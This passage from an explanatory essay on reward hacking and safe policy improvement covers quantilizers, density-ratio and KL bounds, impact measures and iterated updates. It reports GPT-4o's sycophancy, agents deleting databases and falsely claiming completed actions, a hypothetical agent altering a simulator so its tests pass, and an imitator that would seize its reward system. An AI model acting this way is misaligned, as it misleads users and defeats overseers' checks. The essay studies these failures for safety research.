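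*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) studies a milder case, in which an agent responds partly to its evaluation and partly to what the designers really want. It builds on work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that workers shift effort from hard-to-measure tasks to easy-to-measure ones. For example, an agent might divide its effort between two equally valuable qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it, when the evaluation covers only one. If the evaluation and the designers' real aims influence the agent equally, it puts 80% of its effort into the measured quality and 20% into the other, although an even split would be best.

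The total value in this example falls by only about 5%, so neglect isn't always disastrous. Wang and Huang point out that effort on a measured quality can improve an unmeasured one. In the warehouse, avoiding collisions probably prevents some goods from being crushed.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI had compared the update with its predecessor on many measures, but none of them tracked sycophancy. The comparison was not a formal safe policy improvement guarantee, since nobody had computed a slack or a failure probability, but it had the same kind of gap as a guarantee whose return leaves out a harm.

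OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update's results generally looked good in offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. These tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

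None of the launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favorable numbers, and it launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The Decoder's summary of reporting by The New York Times is less favorable to OpenAI. It says that a candidate labeled "HH" internally did best in the A/B tests because users came back more often, but the team responsible for the model's tone warned against it. In either account, testing the update on more users would only have made OpenAI more confident, because the tests measured whether people liked the model, and some people like being agreed with. Fortune (2026) reported in February that users were protesting OpenAI's plan to retire GPT-4o, partly because they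 found its successor cold.

The training probably contributed too. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. So the training did count sycophancy to some extent, but the launch tests missed it.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and paid too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Some harms may therefore go uncounted only because they appear after measurement ends.

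Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B tests look good, and said it would give more weight to testers' impressions.

### Agents that succeed by breaking rules

The GPT-4o case is a single incident, and OpenAI is the main source for it. Controlled experiments with language-model agents show the same gap more clearly. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained agents on simulated system administration and customer service. The tasks had rules that didn't affect whether a task counted as solved, such as reading a file before changing it or not repeating a request that someone has just refused. Agents rewarded only for outcomes learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode.

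Li and Shi then added a program that checks each action against the rules. It penalizes the agent for breaking a rule and gives it a small credit for doing what a rule requires, while the reward for solving the task stays in place. They also gave the agents a few scripted examples of good behavior early in training. Violations fell to almost zero and task success stayed high in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

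They repeated the comparison on TerminalBench, where agents type real commands into a computer system set up for each task. Here the penalty was for destructive actions, such as deleting a database. The figures are averages over five training runs of a model with 4 billion parameters:

| | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Harmful actions per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
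| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

The difference in tasks solved is within one standard deviation, so the two agents are statistically equal on outcomes. They are close to a real example of the two policies in the warehouse proof. A comparison based on success would score them equally, or score the one that did nearly six times as much harm slightly higher.

The experiment has clear limits. Both agents failed about nine tasks in ten, so the results don't show that a more capable model would succeed as often with the penalty as without it. Li and Shi wrote the rules by hand and ran everything on test systems, although they aim to train agents that make real phone calls. The table also compares two ways of training, so we can't tell from it whether rewarding outcomes made the agent more destructive than it was before training.

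A penalty alone has the opposite problem, because it leaves out the useful work. When Li and Shi trained a larger model to prove theorems and only penalized its errors, its success fell to almost zero in all three runs, because the easiest way to avoid errors is not to try.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found hidden violations in more capable models. They tested three, including GPT-5, on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. Depending on the model and the setting, 27% to 78% of the successes included a hidden violation, such as breaking company policy or claiming to have done something the agent hadn't done. The models solved 18% to 58% of tasks in all four attempts, but only 2% to 24% if every attempt also had to be free of violations.

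These percentages are less certain than the TerminalBench counts because GPT-5 judged the conversations, including its own. Some violations, such as leaving a customer's question unanswered, are also closer to poor service than to harm.

### Why not just add the missing measure?

The obvious remedy for a known harm is to count it. The warehouse owner could fit sensors and subtract 20 points for each crushed item. The flimsy-box policy would then score 80 against the old policy's 88, which would be a good reason to reject it. The owner would first have to collect new logs, because the old ones don't record crushed goods.

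This worked fairly well for sycophancy. OpenAI scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main non-reasoning model. In early tests with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones.

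The results with real users are more convincing, because a test that reuses the training score would miss any harm the score misses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends judging an improvement by evidence independent of the score that produced it.

Adding measures doesn't account for harms that nobody has identified yet, and some identified harms are hard to record. In the same document, OpenAI described emotional dependency as particularly challenging to measure, partly because it seemed to be rare. In an addendum that October, OpenAI introduced new test sets and reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. This was real progress, but a very large number of people had already used the models by then.

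When nobody can write a rule for a harm, a model could judge it instead. Li and Shi tried this on airline customer service, where the hard part is often working out what the customer wants. A model that reviewed its own conversations spotted failures much better than hand-written rules did, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.63 against 0.23. But when they used its judgments as the training reward, the agent's task score fell from 0.01 to zero. With the ordinary outcome reward, it rose from 0.09 to 0.50.

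In another of their experiments, a model acting as judge caught every violation and only about 6% of its flags were false alarms, yet training on its judgments still failed. A judge that can find problems may therefore still not be good enough to train on. These were small models, though, and OpenAI's sycophancy score evidently did work as a reward.

Training can neglect a harm, even one that is measured well, when it is combined with other measures into a single score. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a fixed weighted sum can steer training towards whichever parts are easier to improve, even if every part is a sensible measure. A separate limit on crushed goods would avoid this.

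Wang and Huang argue that the list of things to measure grows too fast for anyone to keep up. An agent with 10 tools has 45 pairs of tools that might interact badly, and one with 20 tools has 190. If the number of checks only doubles when the number of tools doubles, a shrinking share of the interactions gets checked. This is a fair warning, though many of those pairs may be harmless. They also argue that one overall score can't solve the problem because it is a single number. That seems wrong, since the designers' true objective in their own model is also a single number. How well a score works depends on whether all the important qualities affect it.

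In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that designers can usually fix any particular failure once they have identified it, but think there are too many possible failures to list in advance. In one of their examples, a coding agent manages software for a power grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A penalty for changing the thresholds would stop the agent from loosening them, but not from altering the simulator.

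They also prove a lower bound on how much information a safe reward must contain:

bits needed ≥ D / p

A capable agent that tried to bring about a given outcome would have some chance of succeeding, averaged over possible environments. Here p is that chance for the outcome that is easiest to reach. D measures the gap between an acceptable result and what the agent would achieve with an arbitrary reward. If an acceptable result scores 0.5 and an arbitrary reward leads to a score of about 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designer must then supply about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes.

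That is a lot to write by hand but little compared with the data used to train a modern language model. Marklund and colleagues reach impossible amounts by supposing that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that a safe reward would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the amount in their formula depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long each takes to describe. The proof also assumes that the agent knows its environment perfectly and that lessons about one harm carry over only to outcomes of the same known kind. A policy learned from warehouse logs is far less capable than that agent, so the bound is a better argument about future systems than about this one.

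Designers can also add measures as problems appear. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can work if people keep revising the reward to include whatever currently matters most, and if the optimizer wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the revisions. But their model assumes that the person can see every attribute, including those outside the reward. OpenAI's staff could see sycophancy within three days by watching how people used the model, but the warehouse owner won't add a penalty for crushed goods until somebody opens the boxes and finds the damage.

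## Does staying close to the old policy limit the uncounted harms?

Limiting how much the robots' behavior changes can limit how many goods they crush, which a guarantee on the return can't do. If the new robots take each action at most three times as often as the old ones did, they can crush at most three times as many goods. This holds even if nobody knows that robots crush goods.

### A limit on how often things happen

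A policy's occupancy measure is how often it visits each state and takes each action there. For the warehouse, this can be the average number of times per shift. Any harm that adds up over the steps of a run is then a sum:

harm per shift = sum over states and actions of (times per shift × average harm each time)

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) writes a policy's return in the same way, but with rewards instead of harms and later steps discounted.

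Now suppose that, for every state and action, the new policy's number of times is at most c times the old policy's. The average harm from an action in a given state depends on the environment, so it is the same under both policies. As long as it is never negative, each term in the new sum is at most c times the matching term in the old one. Therefore:

harm under new policy ≤ c × harm under old policy

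For example, suppose the robots crush goods only when they brake hard, and one hard stop in 200 crushes something. The old fleet brakes hard 20 times a shift, so it crushes 0.1 items a shift. If c is 3, the new fleet can brake hard at most 60 times a shift and crushes at most 0.3 items.

The ratio of the new number to the old one is called the density ratio. The proof limits this ratio without any information about the harm, so the same limit applies to scratched floors, frightened packers and anything else the reward leaves out.

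In the example with the flimsy boxes, the new policy took corners faster than the old one ever had. Three times the old count of zero is still zero, so the limit would rule out the new policy without anyone checking the boxes. The limit would also rule out the new policy in the warehouse with sturdy boxes, where fast corners do no damage and the policy earns two more points a shift.

The limit can't rule out a rise in uncounted harm. With c = 1, the new robots couldn't do anything more often than the old ones. In runs of a fixed length, that means they couldn't do anything less often either, so they would behave exactly like the old ones. Any improvement requires a c above 1, which leaves room for some extra uncounted harm.

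The states also have to include whatever affects the harm. In the earlier example of brakes that heat up, the old policy drove fast on half of trips, so a policy that always drives fast has a density ratio of 2 in the recorded states. But collisions on fast trips would more than triple, from 1.5 to about 5 per 1,000 trips overall. The density ratio for fast trips with hot brakes is about 4, but nobody recorded the brake temperature.

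Finally, capping how often the new policy does each thing doesn't stop it from doing something useful less often. If the old robots reported spills without being rewarded for it, the new ones could stop. The proof would limit the resulting accidents only if the states recorded where the spills were.

### Quantilizers

This reasoning comes from work on quantilizers, a kind of agent that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. Taylor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. As MIRI's *New paper* explains, a quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the things a person might do, ranks them by expected score, and picks at random from the top few percent.

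A quantilizer that picks from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under that distribution. Picking from the top 10% therefore causes at most ten times as much harm on average as following the trusted distribution, and picking from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a heap of apples that contains one rotten one. Suppose the heap has 1,000 apples and a faulty ranking puts the rotten one first. Someone who always takes the top-ranked apple will get the rotten one, but someone who picks at random from the top 10% has a 1% chance of getting it.

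In the warehouse, the trusted distribution could be over the plans that the old policy might follow for a whole shift. Picking at random from the best third of these plans would make c equal 3.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides true performance into a stated reward and an unstated part. If the unstated part can only be a loss, and the trusted behavior loses at most k on average, then:

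true performance of quantilizer ≥ its stated return − k/q

If one crushed item is as bad as losing 20 deliveries, as before, the old fleet's true performance is 88 points a shift, after subtracting an unstated loss of 2. With q = 1/3, the new policy's unstated loss could be as high as 6, so the owner can be sure of an overall improvement only if its stated return is above 94.

The guarantee is weaker if the unstated effects can also be benefits. Suppose half of the old plans do 10 points of unstated damage and the other half bring 10 points of unstated benefit. The average is zero, so k is zero, but a quantilizer that picks from the top half might pick only the damaging plans and lose 10 points. Carey proves that if there is no limit on how large the unstated benefits can be, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

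Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a stated reward that an optimizer could exploit:

- In Mountain Car, the stated reward was for being far to the right. The optimizer stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish.
- In Hopper, it was for leaning forward. The optimizer leaned forward and fell over.
- In Video Pinball, it was the game's own score. The optimizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely, although the designer wanted a high score without this trick.

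The quantilizers had higher true performance than the optimizer on all three tasks, but they beat plain imitation only in Hopper. There, a quantilizer that copied the top 1% of human demonstrations did much better than imitation, which copies all of them, while quantilizers that copied larger shares differed little from imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

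Video Pinball was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee, because the unstated part of the goal could only be a loss. But the guarantee applies to a quantilizer that knows the trusted distribution exactly, and Carey's quantilizer learned to imitate a few hundred recorded games. These results support the claim that limiting optimization reduces exploitation, but they are weak evidence that limited optimization does better than no optimization.

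*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that optimizing less strongly is unlikely to be a worthwhile safety measure, because it restricts an agent's planning everywhere and so significantly reduces performance. This seems right for a system that is valuable because it finds strategies people wouldn't. The objection is weaker in a warehouse, where a threefold limit still allows a lot of improvement.

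### Small changes at every step

MIRI's summary mentions that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One concern is that the limits multiply over repeated choices. If an agent picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of ten actions can become up to 10 billion times as likely as under the old policy.

Even a strict limit on how much each action's probability can change may allow large changes over a long run. Suppose a robot passes 100 junctions in a shift, and its brakes catch fire only if it never stops at any of them. The old policy drives through each junction without stopping with probability 0.95, so it passes all 100 without stopping in about 0.6% of shifts. The new policy raises that probability to 0.9975, only 1.05 times as high, but it passes all 100 without stopping in about 78% of shifts.

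The number of fires rises about 131-fold, which is 1.05 to the hundredth power. To keep the ratio for a 100-step run below 3, the ratio at each step would have to stay below about 1.011.

SPIBB doesn't prevent this kind of increase. In the earlier example, robots trained with SPIBB went through the crossing four times as often, so the density ratio for cutting across the packing line was 4, even though the probability of cutting across on each visit hadn't changed.

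Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulation of diabetes treatment. A policy rewarded for saving money on insulin tended to give slightly less of it than the old policy in each situation. Its action probabilities were similar to the old policy's, but the patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

They also prove that penalties on differences in action probabilities, with almost no exceptions, cannot guarantee that the new policy earns more true reward than the old one. In one version of their example, the old policy leaves a good state with probability 1% at each step, and the new policy leaves it with probability 2%. The new policy then spends about a third more time in a bad state that the stated reward wrongly favors. As the steps get shorter relative to the run, the penalty shrinks towards zero but the harm remains.

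The occupancy measure avoids this problem because it counts the situations a policy gets into as well as its choices there. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to decisions made in sequence and presents an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so quantilizing in this setting isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

But occupancy is harder to check than action probabilities. A developer can usually compute how likely each policy is to take an action in a given state. To know how often a policy will reach that state, the developer also has to know how the environment responds to the policy's actions.

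### From a better proxy to a better policy

The c-fold bound limits harm but doesn't show whether the new policy is better overall. Laidlaw and colleagues studied when a higher proxy reward, the reward that designers measure and optimize, guarantees a higher true reward. In one traffic simulation, the proxy was the average speed of all vehicles and the true reward was for short commutes. Higher average speeds usually mean shorter commutes. But when the researchers trained self-driving cars on the proxy, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic sped up while the vehicles behind them waited indefinitely.

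Laidlaw and colleagues call it reward hacking when optimizing the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy. So their standard is also "no worse than the baseline", but it applies to the true reward, which nobody can fully measure.

They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r above zero over the states and actions that the base policy visits. They then prove the following bound, with each gain over the base policy in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy:

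true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

Here χ² (chi-squared divergence) is the average density ratio along the new policy's runs, minus one. It is zero if the two policies behave identically, and it can't exceed c − 1 if no density ratio exceeds c. The new policy must also never do anything the base policy never does.

The proof has three steps:

1. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy.
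2. Subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. What remains has a variance of 1 − r² under the base policy.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching to the new policy can change the average of this remainder by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must come from a gain in the true reward.

Suppose the proxy gain is 0.4 and χ² is 0.25. If r is 0.8, the true gain is at least 0.125. If r is 0.4, the lower bound is about −0.15, so the new policy might be worse than the old one.

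A worse proxy reduces the largest gain that the bound can guarantee, because the penalty outweighs the 1/r in the formula. For a given χ², that gain is 0.5 × √χ² when r is 0.8 and about 0.21 × √χ² when r is 0.4. Sometimes the bound can't rise above zero even though some policy would improve both rewards, and a developer relying on the bound would then keep the base policy.

The main difficulty is that nobody can calculate r without knowing the true reward. To do so, the warehouse owner would have to know about the crushed goods. The c-fold bound doesn't require r, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement.

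### What happened in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies to maximize the proxy reward minus a penalty for departing from the base policy. Besides traffic and diabetes treatment, they simulated a pandemic in which the proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns. In a small grid world, a robot watering tomatoes could earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looked watered. They also trained a language model with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward.

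The table shows the median true return over five training runs. Higher numbers are better, and the figures for traffic and glucose are in thousands. Both penalties use χ²:

| | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
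| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same method | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the new policy was worse than the base policy in every environment. With a penalty on occupancy, it was better in all of them. It achieved about 86% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward in the glucose task, but only about 11% in the pandemic task. With a penalty on actions instead, the new policy did not beat the base policy in either of these tasks.

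The two penalties are the same for the language model because each run is a single answer to a single prompt. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

These results show that staying close to a decent policy can prevent reward hacking, but they overstate how easy it is. The table reports the best penalty strength for each method, which the researchers needed the true reward to identify. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that choosing the strength this way isn't possible in practice. They also found that the trained policies sometimes visited states that the base policy never did, where the theorem offers no protection. This happened because the neural network that estimated the density ratios was undertrained.

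Liu and colleagues instead calculate the worst true reward that is compatible with a given r, and train the policy to do as well as possible under it. Their bound is tighter:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

With a proxy gain of 0.4, χ² of 0.25 and r of 0.8, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.125 to 0.14. In experiments on the same kinds of tasks, the newer method's policies did better than the earlier method's under the worst-case reward and remained competitive under the true reward.

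They still have to choose r, and they know of no principled way to do so. They trained policies with several values of r and kept the value that gave the best worst-case return. This value was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose. Choosing r this way avoids using the true reward, but it doesn't show that the true correlation is that high.

### Can an agent do without the old policy?

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, note that methods which stay near a safe reference policy have to trade off preventing hacks against allowing real improvements. Their method has no reference policy. When the agent has a surprising experience, the method simulates further training with and without that experience, and scores the two resulting policies using what the agent has learned so far about rewards. It discards the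 experience if learning from it would lower the score.

In four grid worlds and three robot tasks, this method prevented the hacks and performed comparably to agents trained on the true reward. In one task, a robot arm could earn 50 extra points by keeping still near a hidden button. An ordinary agent learned to do so, but the agent using this method rejected the experience because it led to worse performance on the original task.

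The method still needs initial data without any hacks. If the agent's estimate of every policy's true return is within ε, an experience the agent accepts lowers the true return by at most 2ε compared with ignoring that experience. But the agent learns its estimate from the observed rewards. If those rewards never counted crushed goods, ε has to be large enough to cover that loss, and the guarantee doesn't help. A density-ratio limit would still work in that case.

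### Staying close to an imitation

Developers of language models usually limit change with KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the new policy's runs. The logarithm shrinks large ratios, so a ratio of 1,000 counts as 999 in the χ² average but only 6.9 in the KL average. Under a KL limit of 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), a behavior that the old policy shows in one run out of about 22,000 could occur in every run of the new policy.

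*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that staying close to the old policy can fail to limit these harms when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose a model gives a certain worthless answer once in a million times, and the reward overrates it by a million points. Raising the answer's probability to one in a thousand adds about 1,000 points to the average reward, but moves the model only about 0.006 nats from the old policy, measured by KL divergence. The other 99.9% of answers needn't change, so the model can score far higher without becoming more useful.

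Kwa and colleagues find that the problem disappears when errors are light-tailed, and that loosening the KL penalty can then lead to real gains. They measured reward models that were consistent with light tails, but warn that future rewards may not be, since heavy tails are common in the real world.

Even a strict KL limit can fail if the reference is only an imitation of the trusted policy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, give a very short counterexample:

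- A trusted person never takes some action. An imitation of that person takes it 1% of the time.
- The new policy also takes it 1% of the time. It has zero KL divergence from the imitation but infinite KL divergence from the trusted person.

The imitation is accurate by the usual measure, since the KL divergence of the trusted person from the imitation is only about 0.01. But if the action is catastrophic, the imitation's 1% chance of taking it is far too high. The c-fold bound has the same problem, because with c = 3 relative to the imitation, the new policy could take the action 3% of the time.

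The paper's main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that assigns weight to every computable explanation of the trusted person's behavior, with more weight on simpler ones. One explanation is that the person acts normally until some unprecedented event, and then does whatever earns the most reward. Data from before the event can't count against this explanation, because it predicts the same behavior as the ordinary one until then.

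The imitator must therefore give this explanation some weight, and more weight if the event and the reward are simple to describe. After the event, a reward-seeking agent can act as the explanation predicts and earn close to the maximum reward. The total KL divergence is limited by the length of a short computer program, no matter how long the agent continues or how safely the trusted person behaved. Simple unprecedented events become harder to find as training data grows, but the difficulty increases extremely slowly.

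This matters if the maximum reward requires something terrible, such as taking control of the reward system. The theorem doesn't show that a real language model would do this, since nobody can build the idealized imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested whether a real model has the weakness the proof relies on.

In one experiment, the language model Mixtral wrote conversations between a teacher and a student. An agent was trained to play the teacher, with a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies and a limit on the total KL divergence from Mixtral over each conversation. When the limit was 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and gave the agent half the maximum reward. The first few silences used up much of the allowed divergence, but after them Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added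 little more.

With a budget of 10 nats, the agent tried the same thing with moderate success. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 training conversations has a teacher who keeps silent like this. If so, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the imitation while moving more than 10 nats away from the people being imitated.

GPT-3.5, another language model, compared pairs of conversations and chose the original Mixtral teacher over the 10-nat agent in 85% of pairs and over the 20-nat agent in 89%. When the researchers made the conversations longer without raising the 20-nat budget, the agent was silent even more often, although its average KL divergence per word was lower. A small KL divergence per word is therefore not very reassuring.

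The test shows that a trained agent can find and amplify simple behaviors that an imitation model gives only a low probability. It doesn't show that near-maximal rewards generally come from simple behavior, which the theorem also requires, and the behavior it produced, a silent teacher, is not a catastrophe.

A limit on KL divergence from the reference policy at least rules out actions the reference never takes, since any policy that sometimes takes one has infinite KL divergence. A limit on total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved, would allow a small chance of something the trusted person would never do, even if the reference imitated that person perfectly.

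Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It considers several plausible explanations of the trusted person's behavior and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. When these probabilities add up to less than one, the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If the true explanation is among those it considers, a policy close to the imitator's is also close to the trusted person's. Nobody yet knows a practical way to build this imitator.

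### Low impact on the world

Even a c-fold limit relative to the true old policy may allow too many catastrophes. If the robots cause a serious fire once in 100,000 shifts under the old policy, a company with 1,000 warehouses would have about 11 such fires a year, and a threefold limit would allow about 33. The company could choose a smaller c, or set it from data as *Conformal Policy Control* does. But resetting the reference policy after each update could loosen the limit again.

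The bound is much better at preventing new kinds of catastrophe. If the old policy has no chance of causing a disaster, the new one has none either, whatever c is. But the absence of disasters in the logs doesn't prove that the old policy's risk is zero.

Staying close to the old policy is also different from having little effect on the world. If the old robots always drove on the right side of each aisle and the new ones drove on the left, some density ratios would be infinite, even though the change might not matter to anyone. And a small change in behavior can have a large effect. If a dam controller opens the floodgates in 0.2% of storms instead of 0.1%, the density ratio is only 2, but the extra openings could destroy a town.

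Impact measures try to limit the effect itself, usually by comparing it with what would happen if the agent did nothing. One of them, relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues developed, penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach:

penalty = average over states of max(0, reachability after inaction − reachability after the agent's actions)

Suppose a robot can stand in any of ten places and a box is either intact or crushed, which makes 20 states. Crushing the box puts the ten states with an intact box permanently out of reach. If we count each state as either reachable or not, the penalty is 10/20 = 0.5. Driving around the box leaves all 20 states reachable, so it has no penalty.

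Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues developed, looks at goals instead of states. It gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalizes actions that change how well it could achieve them, compared with doing nothing:

penalty = average over extra goals of |value attainable after the action − value attainable after doing nothing|

The agent doesn't pursue these goals. The penalty discourages it from destroying things it might need for them and from gaining a lot of power to achieve them.

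Impact measures penalize harms that the old policy also caused, while a density-ratio limit does not. If the old robots crush a box on every shift and the new robots do the same, the ratio is 1, so the limit allows it, but an impact measure penalizes each crushed box. This is an advantage when the old policy is bad.

Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline. A robot carrying a heavy load down a ramp could cause an accident if it suddenly did nothing, and hospital patients may depend on a treatment policy continuing. Impact measures can also penalize effects that people want, so designers have to decide how strong the penalty should be.

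An impact measure can miss the crushed goods too. If the robot's sensors can't tell a crushed box from an intact one, crushing it doesn't appear to make any state unreachable. The density-ratio limit doesn't require anyone to see the damage, as long as the records include how often the robots brake hard or do other things that cause it.

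## What happens when each new policy becomes the next baseline?

A company that has learned one policy from its logs will usually want to do it again. After running the new warehouse policy for a few months, the owner has logs from it and can use it as the baseline for finding a better one. Even if every update meets its guarantee, the latest policy can end up far from the original.

### How the limits loosen

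Suppose each update has a failure probability of 5%, a slack of two points and a density ratio of at most 3, all measured against the policy just before it. The limits then loosen like this:

| Rounds | Bound on the chance of any failure | Chance if rounds are independent | Lowest return allowed if no round fails | Largest density ratio to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 88 | 3 |
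| 2 | 10% | 10% | 86 | 9 |
| 5 | 25% | 23% | 80 | 243 |
| 10 | 50% | 40% | 70 | 59,049 |
| 20 | 100% | 64% | 50 | about 3.5 billion |

In a 2015 paper, Thomas and colleagues bounded the chance of failure at 2δ for Daedalus, an algorithm that repeats their test as new runs come in. After a reader pointed out a mistake, Thomas issued an erratum that changed the bound to kδ, where k is the number of rounds. With δ at 0.05, the original bound meant that a company could update its policy every day for a year with at most a 10% chance of ever falling below the floor. The corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds and gives no guarantee from then on.

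The corrected bound adds up the chance of failure in each round, so it may be too pessimistic. If the rounds were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − (1 − δ)^k, or about 64% after 20 rounds. But the rounds share training data, and Thomas left open whether the lower figure applies.

Twenty rounds should still produce no more than one failure on average. But a single failure may lower the baseline a lot, because the guarantee doesn't limit how bad a failure is. If the seventh update brings the fleet's return down to 60, the eighth only has to reach 58.

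The slack adds up even if no round fails. After 20 rounds, the guaranteed return has fallen from 90 to 50, the same return as a fleet that makes 100 deliveries and has a collision every shift. An owner who would have rejected that fleet could end up with it after 20 updates that each met the guarantee.

The actual return may well rise instead, since these methods search for the policy with the highest estimated return. A decline becomes more likely when little improvement is left, because the candidates that look best are more likely to be ones whose returns were overestimated by chance. With no slack, as in the test by Sawarni and colleagues, the floor falls only if a round fails.

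Density ratios multiply across updates. The original robots crush 0.1 items a shift, so a limit of 3 per update allows up to 0.3 after one update and 0.9 after two. To keep the total ratio below 3 over 20 rounds, each round's ratio would have to stay below about 1.056.

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) shows how little a limit on each update restricts the total change over many updates. In its scheme, an update can multiply the probability of any action by a factor between 2 − C and C, where C is between 1 and 2. With C at 1.5, an action that the policy takes 1% of the time could reach 58% after ten updates. The paper proves that, in a finite environment where the algorithm can evaluate actions exactly, the policy improves steadily and its return converges to the best possible.

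When each new policy becomes the next baseline, the chain of policies eventually earns as much reward as an optimizer with no limits. That is good if the reward is right. If the reward doesn't penalize crushed goods, small steps only delay the damage. The delay could still be useful if someone opens the boxes in the meantime and finds the damage.

### Resetting the reference model

Developers of language models sometimes move the baseline on purpose. They train a model for high proxy reward, with a KL penalty for departing from a reference model, and periodically replace the reference with the current model. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied why this can work better than keeping the original reference.

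In theory, resets should be no different from a weaker penalty. If β is the strength of the penalty and each round of training reaches its optimum, then after k rounds:

probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(k × proxy reward / β)

Training for k rounds with a penalty of β, using each new policy as the next baseline, has the same optimum as a single round with a penalty of β/k. With β at 0.3, the first round multiplies the probability of an answer, relative to one that scores a point lower, by about 28. Five rounds multiply it by about 17 million, as does one round with β at 0.06.

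The researchers tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. A large reward model stood in for the true reward, and a smaller one trained on its judgments served as the proxy. The table shows how often the large model preferred the trained model's summary to a reference summary:

| Model | Original reference kept | Reference reset |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
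| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

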